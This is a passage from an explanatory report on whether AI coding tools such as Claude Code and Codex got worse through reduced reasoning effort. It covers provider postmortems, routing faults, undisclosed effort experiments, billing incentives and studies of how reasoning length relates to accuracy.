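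Anthropic also did not report a result from the inquiry into the turns with no reasoning, which Cherny had said he was pursuing with the model team. The company has kept adaptive thinking. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that adaptive thinking is always on in that model and that developers can't disable thinking.

InfoQ also relays two points from Reddit users. Some said that Claude Code sends subtasks to Haiku, Anthropic's cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that only the detailed logs show it. Another said that instructions to be brief were still in the system prompt after the announced reversal. This user wrote a script to counteract five bad habits and found that the output improved. InfoQ takes the improvement as support for Anthropic's diagnosis of the length limit, but the support is weak because the script targeted several habits at once and the article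 gives no measurements.

### Objections to the delay and the secrecy

Rajesh Jethwa, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Digiterre, welcomed the postmortem but told LeadDev that it had come about seven weeks after the first change. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, said "a month to get this out is crummy" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*). In the postmortem, Anthropic explained the delay by saying that the reports were hard to separate from noise and that its own staff couldn't reproduce the problems.

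Kennedy had also told Forbes that his team measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code. Nolan says the team tracked defects, security problems and completed tasks, but doesn't say how it combined them or which weeks it compared. Nolan also cites tests by the security company Veracode, in which Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks and Opus 4.1 did so in 51%. A one-point difference between two models is almost no evidence about whether Claude Code got worse over the spring.

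Many users were angrier about Anthropic's earlier replies than about the faults. Several said they felt "gaslit" because the company had first implied that nothing was wrong. Fortune reported that a spokesperson had defended the lower effort setting by saying that the changelog listed it. The changelog did list that change, but it omitted others. The entries for 26 March include a new suggestion that returning users clear their sessions, but do not mention deleting old thinking. The entries for 16 April omit the length limit, and the long list of fixes for version 2.1.101 omits the repair of the caching fault. The decision to stop generating thinking summaries appears under 1 April, almost three weeks after the last thinking text vanished from Vanik's logs.

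Anthropic told Nolan that it had documented the technical causes "in full". It has promised to test every change to the system prompt on each model, roll out risky changes gradually, have more staff use the public build, and explain product decisions on a new X account. It did not promise to tell users whenever the system prompt changes, which a commenter quoted by InfoQ had requested because Anthropic's published benchmark results may have been produced with an older prompt.

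Critics also suspected that the real motive was a shortage of computing power. Anthropic acknowledged to Nolan that demand had strained its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, but attributed the Claude Code problems to the specific faults. According to the postmortem, the first two changes were meant to shorten delays and lower usage for customers. Both would also have saved Anthropic computing power if the caching change had worked, so the published record doesn't show how much each motive mattered.

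Some users objected to the plan behind the caching change as much as to the bug. They had built up long sessions so that Claude would remember its reasoning, and they wanted to choose between paying to restore that reasoning and losing it. Cherny replied in the mfiguiere thread that Claude Code now shows how many tokens a user would save by clearing an old session. When someone complained that Anthropic should have fixed the frozen interface instead of lowering effort, Cherny answered that Anthropic had done both and should have foreseen that people would stick with the default.

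### OpenAI's search for a fault in Codex

Six months earlier, OpenAI had investigated similar complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found no main cause. The complaints had multiplied around the launch of the GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025, but OpenAI saw no obvious problem in its headline product metrics or in its own use of Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team spent a week looking for a cause.

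The team first reduced the differences between what staff and customers were using. All OpenAI employees moved to the public setup, and engineers removed more than 60 feature flags, which turn parts of the software on for some users. A better feedback command let them trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had run it, and they were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. A small group worked only on proposing possible causes and testing them one at a time.

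| Suspect | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse results; OpenAI removed it |
| Compaction (replacing a full conversation with a summary) | More sessions used it over time, and accuracy fell with each repeat |
| Constrained sampling (limiting which tokens the model may pick) | A bug made answers switch language mid-sentence, in under 0.25% of sessions |
| File edits | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which is risky if interrupted |
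| Two months of prompt changes | No contribution to the decline |
| Web search | No contribution to the decline |
| Two stray newline characters in each request | No effect on performance |

OpenAI looked for hardware effects by running evaluations on each type of machine. It also trained statistical models that used details such as the hardware, time of day and software version to predict whether users kept using Codex. The evaluations are stronger evidence, because people stop using a tool for many reasons. The evaluations also show that a provider can find small faults in its serving stack, the layer that Anthropic later ruled out for Claude Code.

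Some of the change came from how people used Codex. Their sessions were about as long as before, but they were connecting it to more outside tools, and OpenAI's evaluations favoured simpler setups. Compaction also became more common, so more conversations ran on summaries of summaries. Both trends could have given users worse results without any change in the model.

Tibo concludes that shifts in behaviour and several small faults combined to produce the complaints. That may be right, but the under-0.25% figure is the only estimate of how many sessions a fault affected. Without estimates for the other faults, readers cannot check whether together they account for what users reported.

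The search missed at least one fault. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, an account by Fitch, an outside developer, traces it to version 0.43 of Codex, which OpenAI had released on 1 October. A new security step ran before the main program started, so the programs that Codex launched could have different environment variables (the settings a program inherits) from the user's shell. OpenAI had evaluated every version since 0.40, including this one. But Fitch explains that the fault appeared only with certain environment layouts, and that the software then silently fell back to another way of working. Fitch reported the cause to OpenAI on 8 January 2026, with benchmarks and steps to reproduce it, and OpenAI fixed it that month.

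## Routing, pricing and live experiments under one model name

The Codex fault that Fitch traced affected only people whose computers had a certain setup. A provider can also, by accident or on purpose, give different service to two people who pick the same model at the same moment. One request may go to a misconfigured server, a smaller model or an experiment with a different effort value, while another is handled as usual. So when some users report a collapse and others report no change, both groups may be right.

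### Misrouted requests at Anthropic

From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's routing sent some ordinary Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for an upcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once, and the answers were worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault at first affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests across servers, increased the share, and it reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished installing it on its own platforms and Google Cloud by 16 September.

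About 30% of Claude Code users sent at least one message that went to the wrong type of server. A low misrouting rate per request can produce a figure like this because people send many messages. If each request has an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 requests has about a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

In practice the requests were not independent, because Anthropic's routing is "sticky", meaning that follow-ups tend to go to the server that handled the earlier request. One developer could therefore get bad answers all afternoon while a colleague with the same model and settings noticed nothing.

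The share of misrouted requests also varied by cloud platform. It peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Google Cloud. In late August, two more faults appeared on Anthropic's own API but not on the other platforms. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The other sometimes excluded the most probable next token, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

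Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The routing fault was also hard to detect because it affected only a small share of requests. Suppose misrouting lowered the success rate on a task by 20 percentage points. At 0.8% of traffic, the average score would fall by 0.16 points, far less than the normal variation between runs. Even in the worst hour, it would fall by only 3.2 points. Anthropic has since promised to run quality tests continuously on its production systems, where test requests can be misrouted just as users' requests can.

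Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change. Anthropic does not say why the other servers gave worse answers, how much worse the answers were, or whether Claude thought less when it wrote them.

### The GPT-5 router and other shared names

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, the name covered three things in ChatGPT: a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router chooses based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". Once users reach their usage limit, "mini" versions of the two models take over. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) presents the router as a convenience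 because people no longer have to pick the right model for a task.

Three people could therefore ask GPT-5 the same question and get answers from three different models. The router might send the first person's question to the fast model and the second's to the reasoning model because it included "think hard". The third person might get an answer from a mini version after reaching the daily usage limit.

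OpenAI also kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models, which responses they preferred and whether the answers were correct. If the router learned that users were happy with fast answers to a certain kind of question, average thinking would fall with no change to either model. A developer would not see this through the API, which gives direct access to the reasoning model.

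GPT-5's router malfunctioned at launch, according to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site. Users also faced rate limits and the sudden removal of older models from ChatGPT, so early complaints about GPT-5 are poor evidence about its reasoning model.

One name can also refer to two models without a router. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT, while Codex and the agent product ChatGPT Work kept the July version. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, distinguishes the two versions by month. Its tables also show that GPT-5.5 Instant, which kept its name through updates in May and June, went from 60% acceptable answers in the original version to 80% and then 83% on a set of difficult prompts about gore.

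OpenAI ran the new version's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings it deploys, to reflect "the vast majority of usage", but ran the capability tests at maximum effort. The capability scores therefore come from a setting that few ChatGPT conversations use.

### Experiments on live users

Software companies often try out a change on a random share of users and compare them with everyone else. If a company ran such an A/B test on effort values, some users would get more thinking than others under the same label.

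OpenAI has confirmed experimenting with reasoning effort in GPT-5.6 Sol. In July 2026, users of the model in Codex and ChatGPT Work were using up their allowances too fast. Thibault Sottiaux ("Tibo"), who wrote up the 2025 Codex investigation, responded with a list of fixes, which the AI engineering newsletter Latent Space summarised. OpenAI had reversed some experimental changes to the model's "juice", its internal word for reasoning effort. It had also cut the context limit from 372,000 tokens to 272,000, reduced how often the model launched extra agents at high and xhigh effort, and made the servers efficient enough to give users about 10% more usage.

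The summary omits the old and new juice values, whether the experimental values were higher or lower, and how many users had them. The reversal appears in a list of remedies for excessive usage, so the experiment may well have made the model think more. Some users nonetheless saw the episode as a "nerf", slang for a deliberate weakening.

The smaller context limit alone could have made answers worse. Long sessions now reached it after 27% fewer tokens, so Codex had to summarise the conversation sooner, and OpenAI had already found that summarising lowered accuracy. A user who noticed worse answers that week might easily have attributed them to the juice.

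A similar claim about Anthropic the following month is unconfirmed. On 23 August 2026, *Why Claude AI's 'high effort' now feels 'low'* (BriefTea, 2026), a sixty-word news item, reported that Anthropic was running an A/B test in Claude Code that made "high" effort behave like the old "low" for some users of versions 2.1.236 and later. It said that Opus 5 and older versions of Claude Code were exempt. *Anthropic Quietly Moving the Goalposts Again* (claudenews, 2026), a blog post, described the change as server-side and linked to a single post on X as its source. Neither account includes a log, a measurement or a statement from Anthropic, and claudenews acknowledges that the reports may be inaccurate.

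Anthropic could easily run such a test, since it can see which version of Claude Code sent a request. But an effect that starts with a particular version could equally come from the harness, for example a new line in the system prompt. Users could check by running an old and a new version side by side on several accounts, with the same tasks, model and effort. A gap on every account would suggest the harness, and a gap on only some would suggest an experiment.

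### Asking a model for its effort number

People who suspect a hidden change sometimes ask the model for its effort number. Cherny gave the number behind Claude Code's medium setting in March 2026 as 85. Because the effort level is part of the model's input, a model may sometimes be able to repeat the number.

Still, a model's answer about its own effort setting is weak evidence. A model cannot measure how much computation it is using. If its input contains no readable number, or if the provider has told it not to reveal one, it may produce a plausible figure. Users have discussed "effort=85" and "juice" online, and a later model may have learned the numbers from its training data. A leading question can also push it towards a particular answer, and asking again in a new conversation may produce a different one.

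Even a correct effort number is hard to compare across models, since a new model at 50 could think longer than an old one at 85. The scale can also change. Anthropic added an xhigh level between high and max with Opus 4.7, according to *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*.

Counting reasoning tokens on a fixed set of prompts is a better test. If accounts with a lower reported number also use far fewer tokens on the same prompts, the number probably reflects a real difference in how much the model reasons.

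### When a tenth of requests get half the thinking

Suppose a model handles 1,000 requests, with thinking lengths spread evenly between 500 and 1,500 tokens, so the median is 1,000. The provider then halves the thinking on 100 randomly chosen requests, so those use between 250 and 750 tokens.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, affected requests | 1,000 | 500 | −50% |
| Median, all requests | 1,000 | 944 | −6% |
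| Mean, all requests | 1,000 | 950 | −5% |

An ordinary change in the mix of tasks could hide a 6% fall in the overall median. The exact figure depends on the spread of lengths, but even if all the shortened requests end up in the bottom half, the new median can't be lower than the old 44th percentile.

Users' experience depends on how the provider picks the requests that get less thinking. If it picks a tenth of accounts, the model's thinking halves on every task for those users and doesn't change for the rest. If it picks individual requests, every user occasionally gets a response with less thinking, and each user's median falls by only about 6%. Sticky routing falls between the two, because it reduces thinking for whole sessions before the user gets the normal amount again.

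### What each kind of billing rewards

API customers pay for every thinking token, so a provider earns more when a model thinks longer. In one of Hallie's examples, the same prompt produces about seven times as many tokens at high effort. On a flat subscription, those extra tokens use more computing power but bring in no more money. Vanik's March usage would have cost an estimated $42,121 at API prices, but the subscription cost about $400 a month. API prices are not Anthropic's costs, but the gap is large enough to show why a provider might want heavy subscribers to use less.

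Customers can rarely tell how much thinking a task needed. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) relates this to the economics of credence goods, such as car repairs, whose quality is hard for buyers to judge even after paying. Sellers of such goods can provide too little or charge for too much. The paper cites research on how providers could profit by misreporting token counts, and a proposal for auctions in which providers compete on quality as well as price. It also considers models sold through a cloud company, an arrangement that has to be worthwhile for both the cloud company and the model's provider.

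Usage limits make a subscription a little more like metered billing, because long thinking uses up the allowance sooner. In its April 2026 postmortem, Anthropic describes effort as a choice between more thinking and "lower latency and fewer usage limit hits". Some subscribers may therefore prefer less thinking on routine work.

Limits also affect what people ask a model to do. In spring 2026 Anthropic raised Claude Code's weekly limits by 50% until 13 July, according to the newsletter item *Claude Code Weekly Limits Jump 50% Through July 13*. From 15 June, paid plans also included credit for scripts and third-party apps. Someone who had been saving Claude for hard problems could now also give it routine edits and automated jobs, and the median thinking length in their logs would fall. When the limits went back down in July, the median could rise again. A price cut can have the same effect,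 since it makes small tasks worth sending.

### Cost per task

The cost of a task is the number of tokens of each kind multiplied by the price of that kind, added together. For a simple API request:

cost = input tokens × input price + (thinking tokens + answer tokens) × output price

A hypothetical coding task uses 100,000 input tokens, 4,000 thinking tokens and 1,000 answer tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it costs $0.375, of which thinking accounts for only $0.06.

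| Change to the invented task | Thinking tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000 | $0.375 |
| All prices fall by a third | 4,000 | $0.250 |
| Caching makes 90% of the input ten times cheaper | 4,000 | $0.132 |
| The model thinks half as much | 2,000 | $0.345 |
| A new tokenizer produces 20% more tokens from the same text | 4,800 | $0.450 |

The price cut and the caching each lower the cost far more than halving the thinking does, and neither changes how the model works. For a coding agent, which sends large amounts of input, a falling cost per task is therefore poor evidence of shorter thinking.

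On benchmarks with short questions, cost follows thinking more closely. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) compares many models with reasoning on and finds that reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7% of the cost of generated text. At that share, halving the thinking would cut that cost by 47%. For GPT-5.5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the reasoning share rises from 76.7% at high effort to 85.5% at xhigh, which means nearly 80% more thinking if the answers stayed the same length.

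A new tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, can also hide a change in thinking. If it produces 20% more tokens from the same text, a model that writes 17% less reasoning text will use about as many tokens as before. Testers can correct for this by running a sample of text through both tokenizers and adjusting the model's token counts by the ratio between the two results. The sample should resemble the model's reasoning, since the ratio may differ between code and ordinary prose.

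Lingjiao Chen and colleagues have studied price reversals, in which a reasoning model with a lower list price costs more to use. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) points out that the provider, architecture, token prices and reasoning mode can all differ at once in such comparisons between models. These comparisons therefore don't show what a customer gets by changing the effort setting on one model.

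### Are the companies saving computing power?

Many users suspect that providers cut thinking to save computing power. Demand has strained supply. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that use of Codex and ChatGPT Work had grown 2.5-fold in a week and that demand for GPT-5.6 Sol might cause "scaling hiccups" (AINews, 2026). Three months earlier, much of the speculation about Claude was that Anthropic was diverting scarce computing power to Mythos, a model it was developing.

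In April 2026, Anthropic restored high effort for business and API customers before individual subscribers, which also fits the suspicion. Fortune reported that people using Pro versions of Cowork or the Claude desktop app could not change the default at the time. But Anthropic may also have expected business customers to mind the extra tokens less.

In its September 2025 postmortem, Anthropic wrote, "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load." In April 2026 it acknowledged the lower default in Claude Code but denied any link to compute constraints or Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026). Outsiders can't check denials about motive. The 2025 statement is also consistent with a lower default if "model quality" means quality at a fixed setting.

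OpenAI says in its post on the efficiency of GPT-5.6 that it trained the model for both task success and efficiency, so that it would take "a more direct path through a task". It also improved efficiency through load balancing, caching and a harness that repeats less work. Shorter thinking could therefore be a deliberate result of training, and could benefit customers too if the answers are just as good.

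Andreas Maier makes the case against the providers in *Turning AI Into Light Bulbs* (2026). Maier compares the medium effort default to the 1,000-hour limit that the Phoebus cartel of lamp makers put on light bulbs in the 1920s. The limit had an engineering argument, since longer life and brighter light did conflict. Maier objects that the sellers chose between them in their own interest and did not tell buyers. The objection is less convincing for Claude Code's default, since a dialog box announced the change and users could reverse it. It would apply better to an undisclosed change in what "high" means.

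Maier also argues that public benchmarks can't settle the matter, because a provider that sets effort for each request could recognise well-known test questions and spend more effort on them. Maier offers no evidence that any company does this. Testers could check by mixing public questions with new ones of similar difficulty and comparing how many reasoning tokens each set uses, although matching the difficulty would take care.

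A useful test of whether server load affects how much a model thinks would be to send identical prompts, with fixed settings, around the clock for several weeks. If thinking fell at peak hours and recovered at night, load would be a likely cause.

### Records that separate the causes

In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) list new weights, altered safety policies, changes to the serving system and ordinary randomness as possible causes of worse answers that customers can't tell apart. They ran 25 coding prompts on several Claude models through the web interface. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next, and they took this as a sign of unannounced infrastructure changes. Chance is at least as likely, since they also found that the same prompt could produce code that passed on one run and failed on another.

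They recommend recording the model identifier and the time with every test. Also recording the effort value, the thinking mode, the harness version, the subscription plan and the number of reasoning tokens would help tell different causes apart.

| Possible cause | Useful record or test |
|---|---|
| A router or fallback chose another model | The model identifier returned with each response |
| The default effort changed | The same prompts with effort stated and with effort left out |
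| An experiment changed what a label means | Reasoning tokens from several accounts, tested at the same time |
| Some servers are faulty | Repeated requests from several accounts and cloud platforms |
| Users are sending different tasks | A fixed set of tasks, run again |

The returned identifier is the easiest of these to collect. It can reveal that a smaller model answered, but it probably would not have revealed the August 2025 fault, when the right model was running on the wrong servers. It also can't show that the meaning of "high" has changed.

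*The Price of Thinking* uses a good design to check the default effort level of Claude Sonnet 5. It pairs requests that set effort to high with requests that leave the effort field out. According to the documentation, both should run at high effort, so a consistent gap would mean that the default does not work as described. The test can't measure the benefit of high effort, because neither request in a pair sets a lower level.

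Detecting an experiment takes more accounts than most people have. If a provider assigns a tenth of accounts at random, a group of five has a 41% chance of including an affected account, and it takes 29 to reach 95%. The accounts should belong to different organisations, in case the provider assigns whole organisations to one group. They should all send the same prompts within the same hour, with the same harness version and an explicit effort value. If a few accounts then use about half as many reasoning tokens as the rest, day after day, an experiment or a sticky routing fault is a likely explanation.

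## Experiments on whether longer thinking gives better answers

Halving the usual number of reasoning tokens harms users only if the answers get worse. This is hard to judge from session logs, because the tasks, the length of the thinking and the quality of the work all vary at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of thinking length by giving a model the same questions repeatedly and changing how long it thinks.

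### Stopping a model partway through its reasoning

*Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?* (Carlon, Ginis and Algaba, 2026) tested what models would have answered if they had stopped reasoning earlier. Each model first reasoned as usual, and every token was saved. The experiment used the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond and 500 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering 14 subjects. The main models were Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and GPT-OSS in its 20-billion and 120-billion-parameter sizes.

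To find the answer after 512 tokens, for example, the researchers kept the first 512 tokens of reasoning, added the text that closes the reasoning, and checked which answer letter had the highest probability. If a run finished sooner, they kept its own answer. On finished runs, this method reproduced the model's own answer at least 98.3% of the time.

| Reasoning tokens allowed | Qwen3-14B, GPQA Diamond | Qwen3-14B, MMLU-Pro | GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA Diamond | GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU-Pro |
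|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.4% | 50.4% | 38.9% | 48.4% |
| 512 | 42.4% | 60.0% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| 2,048 | 53.5% | 70.8% | 67.7% | 78.0% |
| 8,192 | 59.1% | 76.6% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| 16,384 | 62.6% | 76.4% | 69.7% | 78.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B reached almost all of its final accuracy by 2,048 tokens. Qwen3-14B, which writes more, was still improving on GPQA Diamond after 8,192. The content of the reasoning also mattered. When the researchers replaced it with equally long reasoning from a different question, accuracy fell by about 18 points for both Qwen3-14B and GPT-OSS-20B.

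The same technique shows what a lower effort setting does. Suppose GPT-OSS answers a question correctly after 500 tokens at low effort and after 3,000 at high effort. The low-effort run may have reasoned more efficiently, or both runs may have got equally far after 500 tokens and the low-effort run stopped there. The finished answers alone can't show which is right.

Carlon and colleagues therefore cut each high-effort run at the length where the matching low- or medium-effort run had ended. The finished lower-effort runs were 14.5 to 26.3 percentage points more accurate than the interrupted high-effort runs. The researchers then compared pairs of runs at 512 tokens. Most of the lower settings' lead came from pairs in which the lower-effort run had finished and the high-effort run had not. When both were still reasoning, they did not differ reliably.

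Lower effort thus mainly made the model answer sooner. This helps under a tight deadline, but high effort could be more accurate when the model had time to finish. Raising effort from low to medium also improved accuracy on Omni-MATH-2, a set of olympiad-level maths problems without answer choices. GPT-OSS-20B went from 47.8% correct to 61.5%, and GPT-OSS-120B from 61.2% to 70.6%. These figures come from a single run per problem, judged by GPT-5 mini, but the gains are large.

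### Shorter reasoning with no measurable loss

Thinking can also get somewhat shorter without visibly affecting accuracy. When Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B that it had a limited number of reasoning tokens, its reasoning became 12 to 17% shorter, and the size of the stated limit hardly mattered. On GPQA Diamond, the median was about 4,490 tokens when the prompt mentioned no limit, 3,925 with a stated limit of 16,384, and 3,740 with a stated limit of 512.

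With the limit at 16,384, at least 99% of these runs finished, and their reasoning was about an eighth shorter than normal. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond was 62.0% with the instruction and 60.6% without it, and on MMLU-Pro it was 75.7% with and 75.6% without. The 95% confidence intervals make a loss of more than about two points unlikely on either test.

A different instruction, to reason very concisely and reach a usable answer quickly, had a stronger effect. It cut the median reasoning length on MMLU-Pro from 1,083 tokens to 679. At a 512-token cutoff, accuracy rose from 59.7% to 63.5%. Part of the gain came from finishing earlier, but the concise runs were also 2.7 points more accurate in pairs where neither run had finished, so the instruction had improved the reasoning itself. At 2,048 tokens the scores were 73.1% and 72.1%, too close to tell apart. More than a quarter of the ordinary runs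 were still unfinished at that point, so the comparison doesn't show which version would have scored higher without a cutoff.

These results make it hard to infer a loss of quality from a modest fall in thinking length. They are much less relevant to the two-thirds fall in Vanik's Claude Code logs, which came from long programming tasks. Unlike a model answering a multiple-choice question, a coding agent uses its thinking to decide which files to read and which tests to run, and a bad decision early on can spoil hours of work.

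### Why long reasoning often goes with wrong answers

Some research seems to suggest that longer thinking makes answers worse. For *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025), Feng, Kempe and colleagues collected 16 reasoning traces per question from each of ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS. A trace is the full text of the reasoning in one run. The questions were 300 competition maths problems and the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

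Models reason longer on harder questions and also get more of them wrong, so long reasoning would look bad even if it helped. The researchers removed this effect by comparing each reasoning trace only with others on the same question. Most models were still more accurate when their traces were shorter, measured in characters. The pattern was clearest on hard maths problems. On easier ones it was mixed, and some of the DeepSeek models occasionally did better with longer traces.

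But nobody had set the length of those traces, and a trace can be long because its reasoning has gone wrong. Feng and colleagues used another model to map each trace as a graph of steps and mark the abandoned branches. The share of steps in those branches predicted wrong answers in all ten models, more consistently than length did. When the researchers deleted abandoned branches from traces that had ended in a wrong answer, accuracy rose substantially. Abandoned branches therefore seem to cause some errors themselves, by influencing the reasoning that follows.

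Long traces can be less accurate than short ones even when the extra thinking helps. In a hypothetical example, a model attempts one question 100 times. In 60 runs it finds a good approach at once and finishes in 2,000 tokens, and 54 of those runs (90%) give the right answer. In the other 40 it hits a dead end, recovers, and finishes in 6,000 tokens, and 20 of those (50%) give the right answer.

Suppose the provider stops every run at 2,000 tokens. In the 40 runs where the model was struggling, it now has to guess, and only 10 guesses are right. The number of correct answers falls from 74 to 64. Anyone who looked only at the correlation would have expected the limit to improve the results.

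Feng and colleagues also tried choosing among 64 attempts at each problem. Picking the attempt with the smallest share of abandoned steps raised accuracy by up to 10% on AIME 2025, a maths competition, and picking by length helped less. However, choosing the shortest of many attempts is different from making every attempt short. In the invented example, choosing the shortest would select one of the 60 runs that went well from the start, but this would not help a user who gets only one run.

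Devic, Peale and colleagues at Apple use the correlation to estimate how uncertain a model is. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, they show that the length of a trace works about as well for this as asking the model how confident it is. Combining the two could work better, because they carry partly different information. The signal remained after the researchers adjusted for the difficulty of the problem and for a known bias towards length from training. A fall in thinking length could therefore mean that a model has become more confident in its answers. It could equally mean that the model stops too early, and only the scores can show which.

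The idea that each problem has a best reasoning length dates back to at least April 2025, when Marjanović and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on a problem rose with longer reasoning up to a point and then declined. In the stopped runs of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS, accuracy seems to level off instead, since no earlier cutoff clearly beat a later one in any test in the table. But these results are averages over hundreds of questions, so they could hide some problems on which the models found a correct answer and then abandoned it as they kept reasoning.

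More thinking often fails to correct reasoning that started badly. Carlon and colleagues took Qwen3-14B runs that had ended in a wrong answer, cut them off partway and let the model continue from there. When it had to answer immediately, it was right in 20 to 30% of cases, depending on the test and the cutoff. With a long continuation, accuracy rose to between 27 and 38%. In 36 to 56% of cases, the model reached the same wrong answer as before.

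### What Anthropic says about more effort

When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.8, it told users that at higher effort Claude thinks "more frequently and more deeply to give better responses". This claim is compatible with the finding that longer traces tend to be wrong more often. Raising the effort setting lets the model think longer on every attempt, including those that need it most. Feng compared attempts at the same setting, some of which ran long because they were going badly.

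Anthropic also acknowledges, in a guide to the effort setting, that with too much effort Claude may keep checking a correct answer and end up rejecting it. For Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest public model, Anthropic writes that high effort already delivers most of the gain in capability and that gains above that level are uneven. It recommends the max level mainly for measuring the limit of what the model can do.

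Dubach, who writes about AI on a personal site, notes that Claude Opus 5 scored about 63 at both xhigh and max effort on the Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Max effort took roughly 87 more hours of working time across the test set. A provider could have lowered the setting from max to xhigh and saved that time without changing the score.

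Such results can't be attributed to thinking alone, because higher effort on Claude also brings more tool calls. A better score on a coding benchmark might come from opening the right file. GPT-OSS has no files to open when it answers multiple-choice questions, so the whole difference between settings comes from the reasoning. Experiments on coding agents need to record tool calls as well as tokens to show whether the extra thinking or the extra tool calls improved the score.

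### The accuracy-against-tokens curve

To check whether a new release is worse or merely thinks less, a tester can run the same tasks at several effort levels and plot the score at each level against the average number of reasoning tokens per task. The points for one model form its accuracy-against-tokens curve, which typically climbs steeply and then flattens. Changing the effort setting moves a model along its curve, while a better or worse model has a different curve.

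Suppose an old release scores 60% at 4,000 tokens per task and 70% at 8,000. A new release could land in several places:

| Result for the new release | Position | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 70% at 4,000 tokens | Above the old curve | More efficient: it matches the old release's higher score with half the thinking |
| 60% at 4,000 tokens | On the old curve | No better or worse than the old release at a lower setting |
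| 62% at 8,000 tokens | Below the old curve | Worse: it thinks as much as before and scores eight points less |

Users who had been getting 70% from the old release would notice a decline in either of the last two cases, but only the first of these has an easy remedy. If the new release scores 60% at 4,000 tokens, raising the effort until it uses 8,000 may bring back the old result. The tester still has to try it, because two releases can score the same at one token count and differently at another. A new release might match the old one at 4,000 tokens and then level off at 63%.

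More thinking is unlikely to fix a new release that scores 62% at 8,000 tokens. The curve doesn't show whether the problem is in the weights, the serving stack or the harness.

The new release will rarely use exactly 4,000 or 8,000 tokens. For example, it could score 66% at 6,000 tokens. A straight line between the old release's scores at those two points gives 65% at 6,000, so the new release seems slightly ahead. But a curve that flattens lies above the straight line, so the old release might have scored 67% there. Running the old release at an extra effort level near 6,000 tokens would give a more reliable comparison than interpolation.

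Results from small test sets can also be misleading. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. With one independent run per question, the standard error of the difference between scores of 70% and 62% is nearly five points, so even an eight-point fall could be due to chance.

Companies have begun to publish curves of this kind, often with cost in place of tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* charts performance against cost at different effort settings. On Frontier-Bench, a software engineering benchmark, Opus 5 more than doubled the score of Opus 4.8 at a lower cost per task. The two models have the same list prices, so a price cut cannot explain the lower cost.

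The comparison with Claude Fable 5 is less informative about thinking. On CursorBench, a coding benchmark, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task, but Anthropic also charges half as much per token for Opus 5. If the mix of input, output and cached tokens was similar, the two models used about the same number of tokens per task, and the saving came from the lower price.

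Another complication is that some points on the Frontier-Bench curves for Opus 5 and Fable 5 may include work by an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic discloses in a footnote that Opus 4.8 took over when a safety classifier refused a request to either model. Readers can't tell whether this changed the scores noticeably without knowing how often it happened.

An improvement can be clear even without a full curve of score against tokens used. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens*, an article on the DeepLearning.AI site, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 at high effort beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 4.3 percentage points with 48% fewer tokens. Unless Sonnet 4.5 scores higher when it thinks less, it could not match that score with as few tokens. However, Opus is Anthropic's larger and more expensive line, so this compares two classes of model as well as two releases.

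### Why effort labels do not carry over between releases

Effort labels don't correspond across models, so comparing two releases at a single effort level is quicker than drawing curves but less reliable. Anthropic's documents show several ways the labels have shifted.

The same effort label can sit at different points on the scale in different models. When Opus 4.5 was the only Claude model with an effort setting, Anthropic described its default, high, as "maximum effort", because high was the top level. Opus 4.6 has one level above high, called max, and Opus 4.7 has two, xhigh and max. A comparison of all three models at high effort would test Opus 4.5 at its top setting and Opus 4.7 two levels below its top setting.

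The amount of thinking behind each label changes as well:

| Models | What Anthropic has documented |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 keeps more strictly to low and medium effort, and tends to think more at the higher levels |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | Medium effort on Sonnet 5 is comparable to high effort on Sonnet 4.6 |
| Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 | The same level produces a different amount of thinking |
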